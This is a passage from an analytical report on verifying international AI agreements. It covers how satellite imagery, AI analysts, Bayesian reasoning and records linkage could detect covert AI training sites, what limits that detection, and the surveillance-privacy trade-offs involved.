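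Critics have good reason to distrust the existing rules. The court found "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI, which had searched the collected messages for information on protesters and political donors. Just Security argues that language models would weaken three of the main protections. Agencies are supposed to delete most information about Americans after five years unless an official finds that it has intelligence value, but a model could write plausible justifications for keeping millions of messages. Reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a US person," but a model may be able to identify the person from context. Special rules also apply when an analyst searches for an American by name or email address, but a search by meaning can find the same person's messages without using either.

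The government replies that the program is too valuable to lose, and says that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, his main intelligence summary, relies on information from Section 702. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have warned that losing the program would put American forces at greater risk, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). These claims concern the program as a whole, and don't show that it would find a hidden data center in a country whose engineers avoid American services.

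Supporters can also point to reforms. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, explains that FBI staff now need a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. According to the FBI, these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. That is an improvement, but if analysts begin to search by meaning, the official count could stay low while they read more Americans' messages. Kosiba has promised that people will always check that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law, but they would struggle to do so carefully if a model produced thousands of justifications a day.

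Privacy groups and some members of Congress want agencies to get a warrant before they search for Americans' messages. This requirement would not protect foreigners, whose messages would make up most of the material in a search for covert projects abroad. An agreement that relied heavily on interception would also encourage China to monitor American researchers in the same way.

Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale AI computing, because a system that checks everything could put too much information and power in one place. An agency that followed this advice would start with people linked to missing chips or a suspicious building, not every AI researcher in a country. It would read far fewer innocent people's messages, but it would probably miss a project whose chips and building had never attracted suspicion.

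## What a more capable AI analyst adds

An agency that intercepts only suspects' messages can still draw on satellite archives, trade records, company filings and local news from most countries, which is far more material than its staff could examine. An AI analyst could search all of it instead of a sample, work faster than people, read every language, link records from different sources, test rival explanations for what it finds, and choose what satellites and other sensors should observe next. Most published measurements of these benefits concern the speed and coverage of image searches.

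### Searching a whole region

The most detailed public test was a search for missile sites across about 94,000 square kilometers of southeastern China, an area that contained 16 of them (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*). Three students with some experience of satellite images searched the area by eye. They took 60 hours each on average and found between 12 and 15 of the sites.

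The researchers then trained a neural network on 94 missile sites elsewhere in China and ran it over the area in small, overlapping squares. It flagged about 9,300 of 19.7 million squares. Another program merged neighboring flags into 2,079 candidate sites, and six people accepted or rejected each one. Four of the six had never worked with satellite images. These novices finished in 42 minutes on average, about 80 times faster than the students, and were about as accurate.

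China is about 108 times larger than the area the network scanned. At the same rates, one person would need about 6,200 hours, or three years of work, to search the whole country by eye, but 76 hours with the network's help. The scanning would take a little over two days on 100 of the researchers' 2017 graphics cards. An agency with fresh images could therefore search the entire country every month instead of guessing which few provinces to check.

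Data centers would be harder to check, though. Only 15 of the 2,079 candidates were real missile sites, but reviewers could reject each false alarm in about a second because missile sites have a distinctive ring of launch pads. An ordinary-looking building might take ten minutes to check. At the same density of candidates, a search of all of China would produce about 225,000, which would take 37,500 hours to check at ten minutes each. A more capable AI analyst could do most of this checking itself, which would be a bigger advance than faster scanning.

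Other test conditions also made the task easier. The researchers left out the 5 percent of the land that had only coarse images, and trained the network only on sites small enough to fit in its field of view. Even so, they found that a single image often can't show whether a missile site is active, because crews move the launchers.

AI assistance also didn't raise the best score. Two experienced reviewers found 15 of the 16 sites with the network's help, and so did the best student without it. Similarly, in a 2021 Stanford study that the Hoover Institution describes, an algorithm counted trucks traveling from China to North Korea as accurately as an experienced analyst, but 225 times faster. Again, the researchers had told the software what to look for.

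### Maven

Gains in everyday use are smaller. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images for the US government, runs Maven, a program that automatically detects objects in those images. The agency's deputy director, Brett Markham (2026), told Congress in March that Maven had more than 30,000 active users. Military commands had reported that it cut the time to find an object by up to 80 percent in some cases.

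Markham also said that automated tools do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. If people do the other 70 percent at the same pace as before, the same staff can handle about 43 percent more images (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, the agency's head said analysts had sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year, which is close to that figure, though the match may be a coincidence. The same arithmetic shows why an 80-fold gain in searching doesn't make an agency 80 times more productive. If searching takes up a third of the job, even instant searching would increase output by only half.

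The agency will need much more automation just to keep up. Lieutenant General Bredenkamp (2026) told Congress that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If the work grows in proportion and the staff doesn't, the tools will have to do about 77 percent of it.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that 20 people using Maven and a related system had matched or exceeded the performance of a 2,000-person targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war. Computers, satellites and communications have also improved since 2003, so AI probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Targeting teams also look mainly for things already defined as targets, whereas a covert project may look like an ordinary business.

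The NGA trusts its software enough to issue some reports that no person has worked on, labeled "machine-generated GEOINT," short for geospatial intelligence (Freedberg 2025). When MeriTalk published *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency had formally accredited only two image models. Markham gave Congress no figures for misses or false alarms, so his results are hard to compare with those of Marcum and colleagues.

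Worldwide coverage also seems unfinished. In July 2026, the NGA was still looking for commercial AI to detect changes across the globe so that it could keep its basic maps and terrain data current, according to *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026).

### Reading every language and linking records

Foreign agencies seldom read local records in full, for example. China has roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts. If each one posted ten notices a day about land sales, water permits and construction tenders, it would take 140 people, each reading 200 notices a day, to keep up. A language model with 100 billion parameters could read all 28,000 in about four hours on one H100, at 1,000 tokens per notice. Most would be useless, but one might mention a cooling system that is unusually large for a building listed as a records office.

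Linking records can produce information that no single record contains. For example, an invoice might show that "Project 47" had bought 2,000 servers but give no address, and a lease might show that Project 47 was renting an old textile mill. An analyst who found both would know that the servers were probably going to the mill.

False links are hard to avoid. An AI analyst comparing a million companies in one database with a million in another has a trillion possible pairs to consider. Even if it wrongly linked only one pair in a billion, it would produce 1,000 false links. It would have to check each name match against addresses, dates and directors before anyone acted on it.

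Linking records also requires someone to bring them together. The US military does this with Maven Smart System, the related system in the Iraq comparison. It combines satellite intelligence, reports from military units and social media posts, including data at different levels of secrecy. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data analysis systems. Using one system should save time and help analysts notice connections, but the number of systems replaced doesn't show how many of those connections are real.

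### The information limit

Information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting information, sets an exact limit on what any analyst can do. Let S be the facts about a site, D all the data collected, and R a report produced from those data. Then

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; D)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula, called the data-processing inequality, means that the report can't contain more information about the site than the data did.

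An electricity meter that records total use every 15 minutes combines 900 of a training run's one-second cycles into a single reading. A bitcoin mine that used the same amount of electricity would produce an identical reading, so even a perfect analyst with no other evidence could only guess which site was which.

General knowledge doesn't remove the limit. An analyst who knows how data centers are usually built will interpret D better, but any fact about this specific site counts as part of D. The limit also applies to D as a whole, so an analyst can learn more from the invoice and lease for Project 47 together than from the two separately.

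Processing can also lose information. In the missile search, all six reviewers missed the same site because it wasn't on their list. The neural network had detected it with 99.999 percent confidence, but only in one square, and the program that merged the flags discarded isolated ones as probable errors. An AI analyst that could return to the original images might have found it.

A more capable analyst can correct poor analysis but can't recover information missing from the data. *Tracking the Industrial Growth of Modern China with High-Resolution Panchromatic Imagery* (Brewer, 2022) tested whether the night-time brightness of Chinese factories, ports and power stations could reveal how much of each site's land had buildings on it. Brightness explained only 10 percent of the variation between sites, and a neural network's predictions of brightness from daytime photographs explained only 1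 percent. A more flexible formula might do slightly better, but each night-light pixel gives a single brightness value for an area 500 meters across, so no analyst could use it to draw the buildings inside.

A half-meter photograph has a million pixels for the same area. Brewer also tried software that outlined buildings in such photographs, but it often mistook fields, forests and ponds for industrial structures. The study suggests that the lack of color caused these errors, since most of the images were black and white. But people on Brewer's project had also outlined the buildings by hand in 182 of the images, so the images must have contained much of the information the software missed. A better AI analyst could have helped with the photographs but not much with the night lights.

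### Testing explanations and directing sensors

When the existing data isn't enough to answer a question, an AI analyst can work out what to collect next. It would begin by listing the possible explanations and what each one predicts. For example, a large, windowless hall that uses 10 megawatts around the clock could be an AI training site, a bitcoin mine or a refrigerated warehouse.

| Observation | AI training site | Bitcoin mine | Refrigerated warehouse |
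| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daytime photograph | Few trucks | Few trucks | Many trucks and loading docks |
| Thermal image on a normal night | Warm | Warm | Warm |
| Thermal image when electricity is very expensive | Usually still warm | Often cold | Perhaps cooler for a few hours |

Another thermal image on a normal night would be useless, however sharp it was, because it would look the same under all three explanations. A daytime photograph could rule out the warehouse. A thermal image taken when electricity is very expensive would help distinguish a bitcoin mine from a training site. A bitcoin mine can switch off for an hour without losing any work, so its owner often saves money by shutting it down at those times. A training site has expensive chips and a deadline, so it would usually keep running.

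The order of observations also matters. Suppose there are 300 suspect halls, and a thermal satellite that is expensive to use can photograph ten of them per evening. Checking them all would take 30 evenings. If daytime photographs first ruled out 200 of them as warehouses, the satellite would need only ten evenings.

Some observations are possible only for a short time, such as counting the rows for computer racks before the roof goes on. If an AI analyst read in a tender that roofing would begin in June, it could request a satellite image in May. If it found the tender in July, it would be too late, unless a satellite had happened to photograph the site before roofing began.

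A human expert could make the same plan for one building, but an AI analyst could do so for thousands and revise each plan whenever a new image arrived. It might get some of the explanations wrong, and a language model can invent a plausible innocent or incriminating story for almost any building. The analyst should therefore write down what each explanation predicts before the satellite takes the picture, so that it can't adjust the prediction afterwards. An operator who anticipated the test could also pause training on evenings when electricity is expensive to make the site look like a mine.

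There is much less public evidence on these two skills than on finding objects. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* notes that algorithms still can't interpret context the way human analysts do. In his testimony, Markham described sensor direction mainly as people from several organizations working side by side to coordinate the satellites. He said the NGA was adapting AI tools to help with collection, but gave no measure of how much they helped.

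### Image analysis is cheap

Much of this work doesn't require the most advanced AI. In *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, Shilov (2026) reported on a model connected to Chang Guang, a Chinese company that operates the Jilin-1 satellites. The model was trained on 16 A800s, older chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market and that are about a third as fast as an H100. Together they are equivalent to about five H100s, which would cost around $160,000. Even Scher and colleagues' strict treaty would let anyone own that many chips without monitoring.

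The model appears to be *CGEarthEye*, described in a 2025 paper of the same name. The paper reports that its developers trained it on more than 15 million Jilin-1 images with sub-meter resolution, and that it achieved the best results on ten standard datasets. These tests were also easier than a real search, because recognizing objects in a prepared dataset is easier than finding a disguised building somewhere in a country.

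The company had also sold Iran a satellite, which Iran reportedly used to monitor American bases. But The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) notes that the available records don't establish that Iran used the AI model in that operation. The case is good evidence that such a model is cheap to train, but much weaker evidence of what it can do in practice.

According to AlphaGalileo's *Aquila gives satellites a smarter voice*, another team needed even fewer chips. It used four A800s to train Aquila, a model that answers questions about satellite images in ordinary language. The team started from existing image and language models, which greatly reduced the work.

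A company can analyze satellite images without owning satellites. MizarVision, a Chinese firm partly owned by the state, bought commercial images, some from Western suppliers, and used software to recognize military sites in them. The US State Department sanctioned the firm in May 2026 for helping Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*.

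The sanctioned project would have little advantage in recognizing cooling towers. A smaller country could buy images, run its own model and check some of the project's findings. The project would have a greater advantage in harder tasks, such as connecting a water permit, a shell company and a missing engineer, or working out what to look for when no standard signature fits.

### Would a large lead make the world transparent?

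Some people expect AI to make large secrets almost impossible to keep. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* argues that hiding among large amounts of data used to be hard but doable, and that AI processing will force intelligence services to find more extreme workarounds or accept that hiding is difficult. The same argument applies to a covert AI project, which has to buy equipment, hire people, use electricity and release heat. Each activity may leave several records, and a sufficiently capable AI analyst might notice connections between them that people might miss.

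Many of those records are outside any government's control. Amy Zegart told Stanford HAI that sophisticated intelligence can now come from commercial satellites, private companies, amateur researchers and people livestreaming on Facebook. A state can't delete a photograph from a foreign company's archive, even if it can order its own utilities to keep quiet.

Searchers can also reanalyze the entire image archive every time they get a better model, and a project can't change what the older images recorded, such as the design of its cooling plant. A project hidden well enough to escape detection by an AI analyst in 2027 may therefore be found in the same images by a better one in 2029.

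Others think access to data is the bottleneck. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), by a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues that intelligence from human sources still matters. If a covert project recruits quietly, uses old chips and generates its own power, even an extraordinary AI analyst may have very little to analyze unless an informant comes forward.

We can see what divides the two sides by breaking the chance of success into two parts:

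P(found) = P(enough evidence collected) × P(recognized, if collected)

Suppose agencies have enough evidence to expose 40 percent of covert projects but recognize it only half the time, so they find 20 percent of the projects. A perfect analyst working with the same data could find 40 percent, but no more. If it also directed the sensors well enough to raise the share of projects with sufficient evidence to 60 percent, it could find all of those. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People who expect transparency believe that agencies already hold plenty of unrecognized evidence or could easily collect more, while their critics believe that most of the important evidence is out of reach.

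The missile search offers some support to both sides. All three students found two sites that were visible in commercial images but missing from the researchers' initial public list, so useful evidence does go unnoticed in archives. But the best student found as many sites as the experts with AI, which suggests that better analysis stops helping once an analyst has found nearly everything the images show.

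A covert project may also have a capable AI. The project could buy satellite photographs of its own site, run a public image model on them, and keep changing the site until the model stopped flagging it. It could also use a language model to check its invoices and job advertisements for anything that would make an investigator suspicious. Its staff know what they are hiding, so they only have to check whether others could detect it, whereas the searchers have to check a whole country.

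A covert project can use its own AI to test how well it is hidden, but it can't test itself against records it doesn't know about or an AI analyst it has never seen. Its AI might recommend a cover story without knowing that a supplier has already posted a photograph of the delivery. A large lead in AI therefore helps searchers most against projects that leave many traces outside their own government's control. It helps much less against a small project that bought its chips years ago and operates in a closed country. Searchers may then need an informant or a visit to the building before their AI has any evidence to analyze.

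## How weak signs add up to a conclusion

An AI analyst will usually have several weak signs of a covert project rather than proof, such as a building with more cooling than its size suggests, a tenant with no known business and an electrical load that stays flat at night. Each sign has innocent explanations. The analyst can use Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, to work out how much the signs together should change its estimate of the probability that the site is covert. The result depends heavily on how rare covert sites are and on whether the signs come from separate sources.

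### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a site is covert are the probability that it is covert divided by the probability that it is innocent, so a probability of 75 percent is the same as odds of 3. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the site is covert than if it is innocent. If 60 percent of covert sites and 20 percent of innocent ones had cooling towers, a cooling tower would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Evidence that is equally common at both has a ratio of 1, so however suspicious it looks, it doesn't change the probability that a site is covert. Evidence with a ratio below 1 lowers that probability.

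The starting odds that a site is covert, before any evidence about that site, come from the base rate, which is the share of all candidate sites that are covert.

Suppose a country has 30,000 buildings that could house a covert project, and 3 of them do. The starting odds that a given building is covert are 3 to 29,997, or about 0.0001. An AI analyst screens satellite images of all 30,000 and flags 90 percent of the covert sites and 1 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 90. On average, it flags 2.7 covert sites and about 300 other buildings. A flag therefore raises the odds that a building is covert to about 0.009, which is still a probability below 1 percent.

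The analyst then checks company records, which link half of the covert sites and 1 percent of the innocent ones to missing chips. Finally, it consults an allied intelligence agency's list of suspicious buildings, which includes 60 percent of the covert sites and 3 percent of the innocent ones. If the three sources are independent, the search goes like this:

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new source | Covert sites left | Innocent sites left | Odds | Probability that a remaining site is covert |
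| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 3 | 29,997 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Satellite screen | 90 | 2.7 | 300 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| Company records | 50 | 1.35 | 3 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Allied agency's list | 20 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |

The rates are invented, but the result of the first step is realistic. In Marcum and colleagues' search for Chinese missile sites, 15 of the 2,079 candidates (0.7 percent) were real.

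On average, only 0.81 of the 3 covert sites would show up in all three sources (the last row), so an agency that acted only on that much evidence would miss almost three quarters of them. It could catch more by acting once the probability reaches 31 percent. It would then have only about four buildings to visit, most of which would not be covert sites.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody would know that there were 3 covert sites. The base rate is partly a judgment about whether a government would cheat, which satellites can't measure. If a second government thought covert sites were ten times rarer, it would start from odds of 0.00001 and finish at odds of 0.9, a probability of 47 percent. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether the building was probably covert, even if they agreed on all the evidence.

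The likelihood ratios are uncertain too. An agency can measure the satellite screen's false alarm rate by running it on buildings known not to house covert AI projects. But it has no set of known covert projects to test how often the screen detects a real one. It could ask a team to build and hide mock sites, although a foreign government might hide its own differently. An AI analyst that reports a probability of 90 percent should therefore also report how much that figure changes under other reasonable assumptions. If the screen's false alarm rate were 3 percent instead of 1 percent, for example, the probability would fall to 75 percent.

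### When sources copy each other

Multiplying the ratios works only if each one takes account of the evidence already used. The ratio for the allied agency's list should be how much more likely a covert building is to appear on it than an innocent one, counting only buildings that have already failed the satellite and company checks.

Suppose the allied agency had read the same company records. If the records wrongly linked an innocent warehouse to missing chips, the agency would probably have repeated the mistake. Its list might include only 3 percent of innocent buildings in general, but 30 percent of those wrongly linked to the chips. The likelihood ratio is then 60 ÷ 30, or 2, instead of 20. The odds rise from 0.45 to 0.9 and the probability from 31 percent to 47 percent, not to the 90 percent that an analyst who overlooked the shared source would have reported.

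Repetition can make weak evidence look overwhelming. If 50 news articles repeat one anonymous claim, the first provides some evidence, but the other 49 add almost nothing. If 17 clues are independent, and each is only twice as likely at a covert site as at an innocent one, together they would raise the odds in the example from 0.0001 to above 9.

An AI analyst could help by tracing each report's sources. Shared mistakes are particularly useful, because two reports with the same unusual misspelling of a street name probably have a common source. But AI can also make evidence look more independent than it is. If an agency uses five models to examine one photograph, and all five were trained on similar images, they may make the same error, so their agreement is worth little more than one model's result.

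Signs can also overlap without anyone copying anything, because one type of innocent building may show all of them. Suppose every covert site has a flat load, heavy cooling and few visitors. Suppose also that 1 percent of innocent buildings are bitcoin mines, which have all three signs too, and that each sign appears independently at 2 percent of the rest. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of about 34, and multiplying the three gives nearly 38,000. The true ratio for all three is about 100, because almost every innocent building that shows them all is a bitcoin mine. A fourth sign that mines share would add almost nothing. The analyst needs evidence that distinguishes mines from AI sites, such as whether the building keeps running when electricity is very expensive.

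### What it means to find nothing

Investigators also have to decide what to conclude when a search turns up nothing. The same rule applies, with

likelihood ratio of finding nothing = P(nothing found, if a project exists) ÷ P(nothing found, if none exists)

If investigators check every lead well enough to rule out false alarms, the bottom number is 1. The ratio is then just the chance that the search would have missed a real project. Starting from a 50 percent suspicion that a country has one, an empty search has these effects:

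| Chance that the search would have found a real project | Probability that one exists, after finding nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Finding nothing is therefore evidence against a covert project only to the extent that the search would have found one, which depends on what investigators are looking for. Joshua Clymer's satellite classifier missed all four data centers below 10 megawatts in its test, so a clean result from it would be very weak evidence that there are no small sites. Similarly, with the invented leak rates used earlier, a year without leaks would lower a suspected project's probability from 50 percent to about 12 percent for a project with 200 staff, but only to 45 percent for one with 20.

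Repeating a search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. If twelve monthly searches each had a 20 percent chance of finding the project and all found nothing, the suspicion would fall from 50 percent to 6 percent. But repetition doesn't help if the same obstacle blocks every search, as when a satellite can't see into a tunnel. If half of all plausible covert projects were undetectable by this method, a suspicion that started at 50 percent would stay above 33 percent after any number of searches.

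Even good searches leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they will accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical results. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

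Daley expects AI agreements to run into the same difficulty, and argues that better analysis could make it worse in some ways. An AI analyst that finds more violations will also infer more military and commercial secrets from the same data, which gives states a reason to share less. Opponents at home can use any remaining doubt to demand still more access. This seems right as a warning about politics, but the detection rate still matters, because a government that has cut its suspicion to 1 percent can answer those opponents much better than one that has cut it to 44 percent.

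### A model of a hidden Chinese project

The fullest published attempt to put numbers on a covert project is in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The scenario is built around Plan A, a proposal the group recommends but doesn't predict. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them into data centers that both sides can audit. Companies may keep building more capable AI there, but slowly and with their research public.

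A supplement on covert projects estimates how much of the world's AI computing capacity China could obtain by the start of the agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 80 percent confidence interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China runs a competent diversion effort starting one year before the agreement.

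The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate was 1.5 million when the scenario came out. One branch follows a project with about 500,000 H100e, and the scenario also discusses a Chinese site built under a hydroelectric dam. At the usual 40 percent of peak speed, 500,000 H100e could reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months, which would exceed every numerical training cap proposed so far.

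Finding such a project might still be hard. At one kilowatt per chip, 500,000 H100s would draw 500 megawatts. But if computation per watt kept growing 1.6-fold a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips made in 2028 could do the same work with about 30 megawatts. A single large dam could supply that without a visible change in its output.

This estimate depends heavily on the words "unambiguous evidence". Long before then, the United States might know of missing chips, odd invoices and a suspicious valley that together made a covert project 50 or 80 percent likely. China could hide less than the model suggests if the United States was prepared to demand an inspection at that point, and more if it waited for something close to certainty. One critic of the plan argues that people still have to decide whether a gap in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project, because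 the technology can't.

The estimate is also plausible only if the United States becomes much better at tracking chips before the agreement starts. The low end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 290,000 H100e, or about 1.3 percent of the world's capacity, which is close to the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is imperfect, since the smugglers had about three years and left a good deal of evidence. Investigators had already documented allegations and missing chips amounting to about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself.

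Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a simpler version in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the authors expect to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, the pessimistic end of their range. He then says that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips. This doesn't follow, because the supplement's percentages are of the whole world's computing capacity, and China has roughly 9 percent of that on Epoch AI's figures. If China's share stayed the same, 1.4 percent of the world's capacity would be about 15 percent of China's, and the United States would be auditing only about 85 percent.

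### Finding it later

The median diversion estimate of 1.5 million H100e covers only the period up to the start of the agreement. It leaves out the chance of later detection, when a project would have to keep its chips hidden while using them. In the scenario, the other parties are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have better lie detectors and ways to check what AI systems are doing without revealing secrets. The authors think a project of 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered even without these tools, but say they are less sure.

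Small annual chances of detection add up over a decade. If each year's chance is independent, a 15 percent annual chance becomes about 80 percent after ten years, while a 5 percent chance becomes only about 40 percent. But a project that survives its first few years may have done so because it is somewhere the usual methods can't reach, which would make discovery less likely in later years. Lie detectors would help because they don't depend on satellites or chip records, if anyone can make them reliable and persuade the right officials to take the test.

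Many members of the AI Futures Project's team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. The top of their published range is 14 times the bottom. They have asked for more research and think it could improve the model considerably.

### Would the hidden chips be enough?

Plan A can tolerate a hidden project of this size only because it expects the project to be slow. Alexander reports Plan A's calculation that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Readers have asked why it would take so long. In the scenario, an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the restrictions take full effect, but the covert project doesn't produce it until about 2044.

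The reply is that the covert project would have far too little computing power. In 2029, roughly half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research and development, 200 times the project's computing power. If progress were proportional to computing power, the project would need 200 years to match one year of the world's work. The scenario's figure of about 14 years already assumes that progress falls less than proportionally with computing power.

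A more serious objection is that the covert project could use other people's discoveries, since Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses an episode in which researchers see a way to build an AI that learns on the job from relatively little data. Companies around the world soon notice, and the discovery "would be a huge gift" to any covert project. Because chips don't spread the way ideas do, the paper proposes that permitted companies improve their AI mainly by using more computing power, and that research into better algorithms be restricted.

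That answer works as long as nobody finds a drastically more efficient algorithm. By one common estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100. One reader pointed out that a project with 1.5 million H100e would then have enough hardware to run about a million brains, if its researchers knew how. Defenders of the plan reply that most algorithmic progress depends on large-scale experiments, which a covert project couldn't run. Past progress supports them, but it can't rule out an exception, and a single exception might be enough to make the answer fail.

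The detection rate needed also depends on the type of agreement. Under Plan A, the permitted companies keep advancing, so a project with 100,000 hidden chips would have trouble catching up with them. If an agreement instead stopped all frontier development and dismantled the chip factories, the same project could slowly improve its algorithms while no one else advanced. That kind of agreement would therefore need a much higher detection rate.

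Under either arrangement, the search also gets harder over time. Alexander expects that hardware a university might own will eventually be enough to train dangerous AI, which would sharply increase the number of candidate buildings. Parshall thinks 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip cluster. If 3 of them held covert projects, evidence from three independent sources that made a building 90 percent likely to be covert among 30,000 candidates would make it only 53 percent likely.

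## Where concealment and deception defeat analysis

As training dangerous AI requires fewer chips, more buildings can hold them and each leaves fewer traces. Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a site has to be to defeat a search. They divide the enforcement of an agreement into three jobs: checking how owners use declared chips, making sure new chips reach monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a hidden site becomes harder to recognize as it shrinks. Lowering the limit makes the other two jobs more expensive but not impossible, because inspectors can check declared chips one by one and only a few factories make new ones.

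### What each method can find

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e. A site of the largest size draws 100 megawatts and leaves evidence that almost every detection method can use. Smaller sites leave less evidence.

| Method | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Large cooling plant beside a small building | Chillers like those on a hospital | No distinctive equipment |
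| Aircraft and drones | The same plant in more detail | The same chillers in more detail | No distinctive equipment |
| Electricity records | One of 335 to 1,325 large data centers, plus mines and factories | One of 1,325 to 30,000 data centers, plus many other businesses | Looks like an ordinary business |
| Documents and informants | Many staff and suppliers | Fewer of both | Very few of either |

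No size limits are given for intercepted network traffic or ground sensors, because a careful operator can suppress both kinds of evidence. The chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data inside the building, and the little that leaves is irregular.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody tried to hide them. They think nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if operators actively conceal them, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

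They admit the evidence is thin, since the 10,000 figure is based on Joshua Clymer's small classifier test. They say more effort might reveal smaller sites and intelligence agencies may have unpublished capabilities. They also say active concealment has been studied too little, so their range for hidden sites is a judgment rather than a measurement.

For a project that isn't hiding, it is reasonable to treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, so a site that escapes one may show up in the other. But a project inside a steelworks would disguise its cooling and its power use at the same time, so both methods would fail together.

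Their sizes also assume one kilowatt per H100e, which is becoming outdated. By Epoch AI's figures for Google's Omaha site, 10,000 H100e would draw about 7 megawatts in the newest building and about 2 megawatts in the one due in 2028. If satellites can find sites down to 10 megawatts, the smallest site they could find would hold about 14,000 H100e today and about 50,000 in 2028.

### How much computing is enough

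At 40 percent of peak speed, 100 H100e reach 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days, and 10,000 H100e reach 10^26 in the same time.

That is enough for a very capable model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A hidden site of 10,000 H100e could therefore train such a model in under ten months, if its staff knew Anthropic's methods. The caps of 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would have allowed all of those models.

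The disclosure started an argument about whether agreements based on tracking computing power can work. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for most such agreements, because the figure apparently includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100e almost two and a half years, but he thinks newer methods could cut this to about 10^26 FLOP.

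The computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it by a factor of about three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the factor at about six. The table shows how large a site would have to be to train, within 290 days, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Years from now | If needs fall threefold a year | If needs fall sixfold a year |
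| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 280 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |

On either estimate, a site would go from mostly findable to nearly undetectable within about four years. An agreement might slow the decline, since companies made these gains while running large experiments that the agreement could restrict. A covert project would also have to learn about the better algorithms or invent them itself.

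Some improvements need no new large training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, because the company had improved the later stage, post-training. A covert project could skip the first stage by starting from a model with public weights. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty therefore has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. But the treaty lets anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring, and those could reach the cap in about six months.

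Inventing something new takes much more computing than the final run, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

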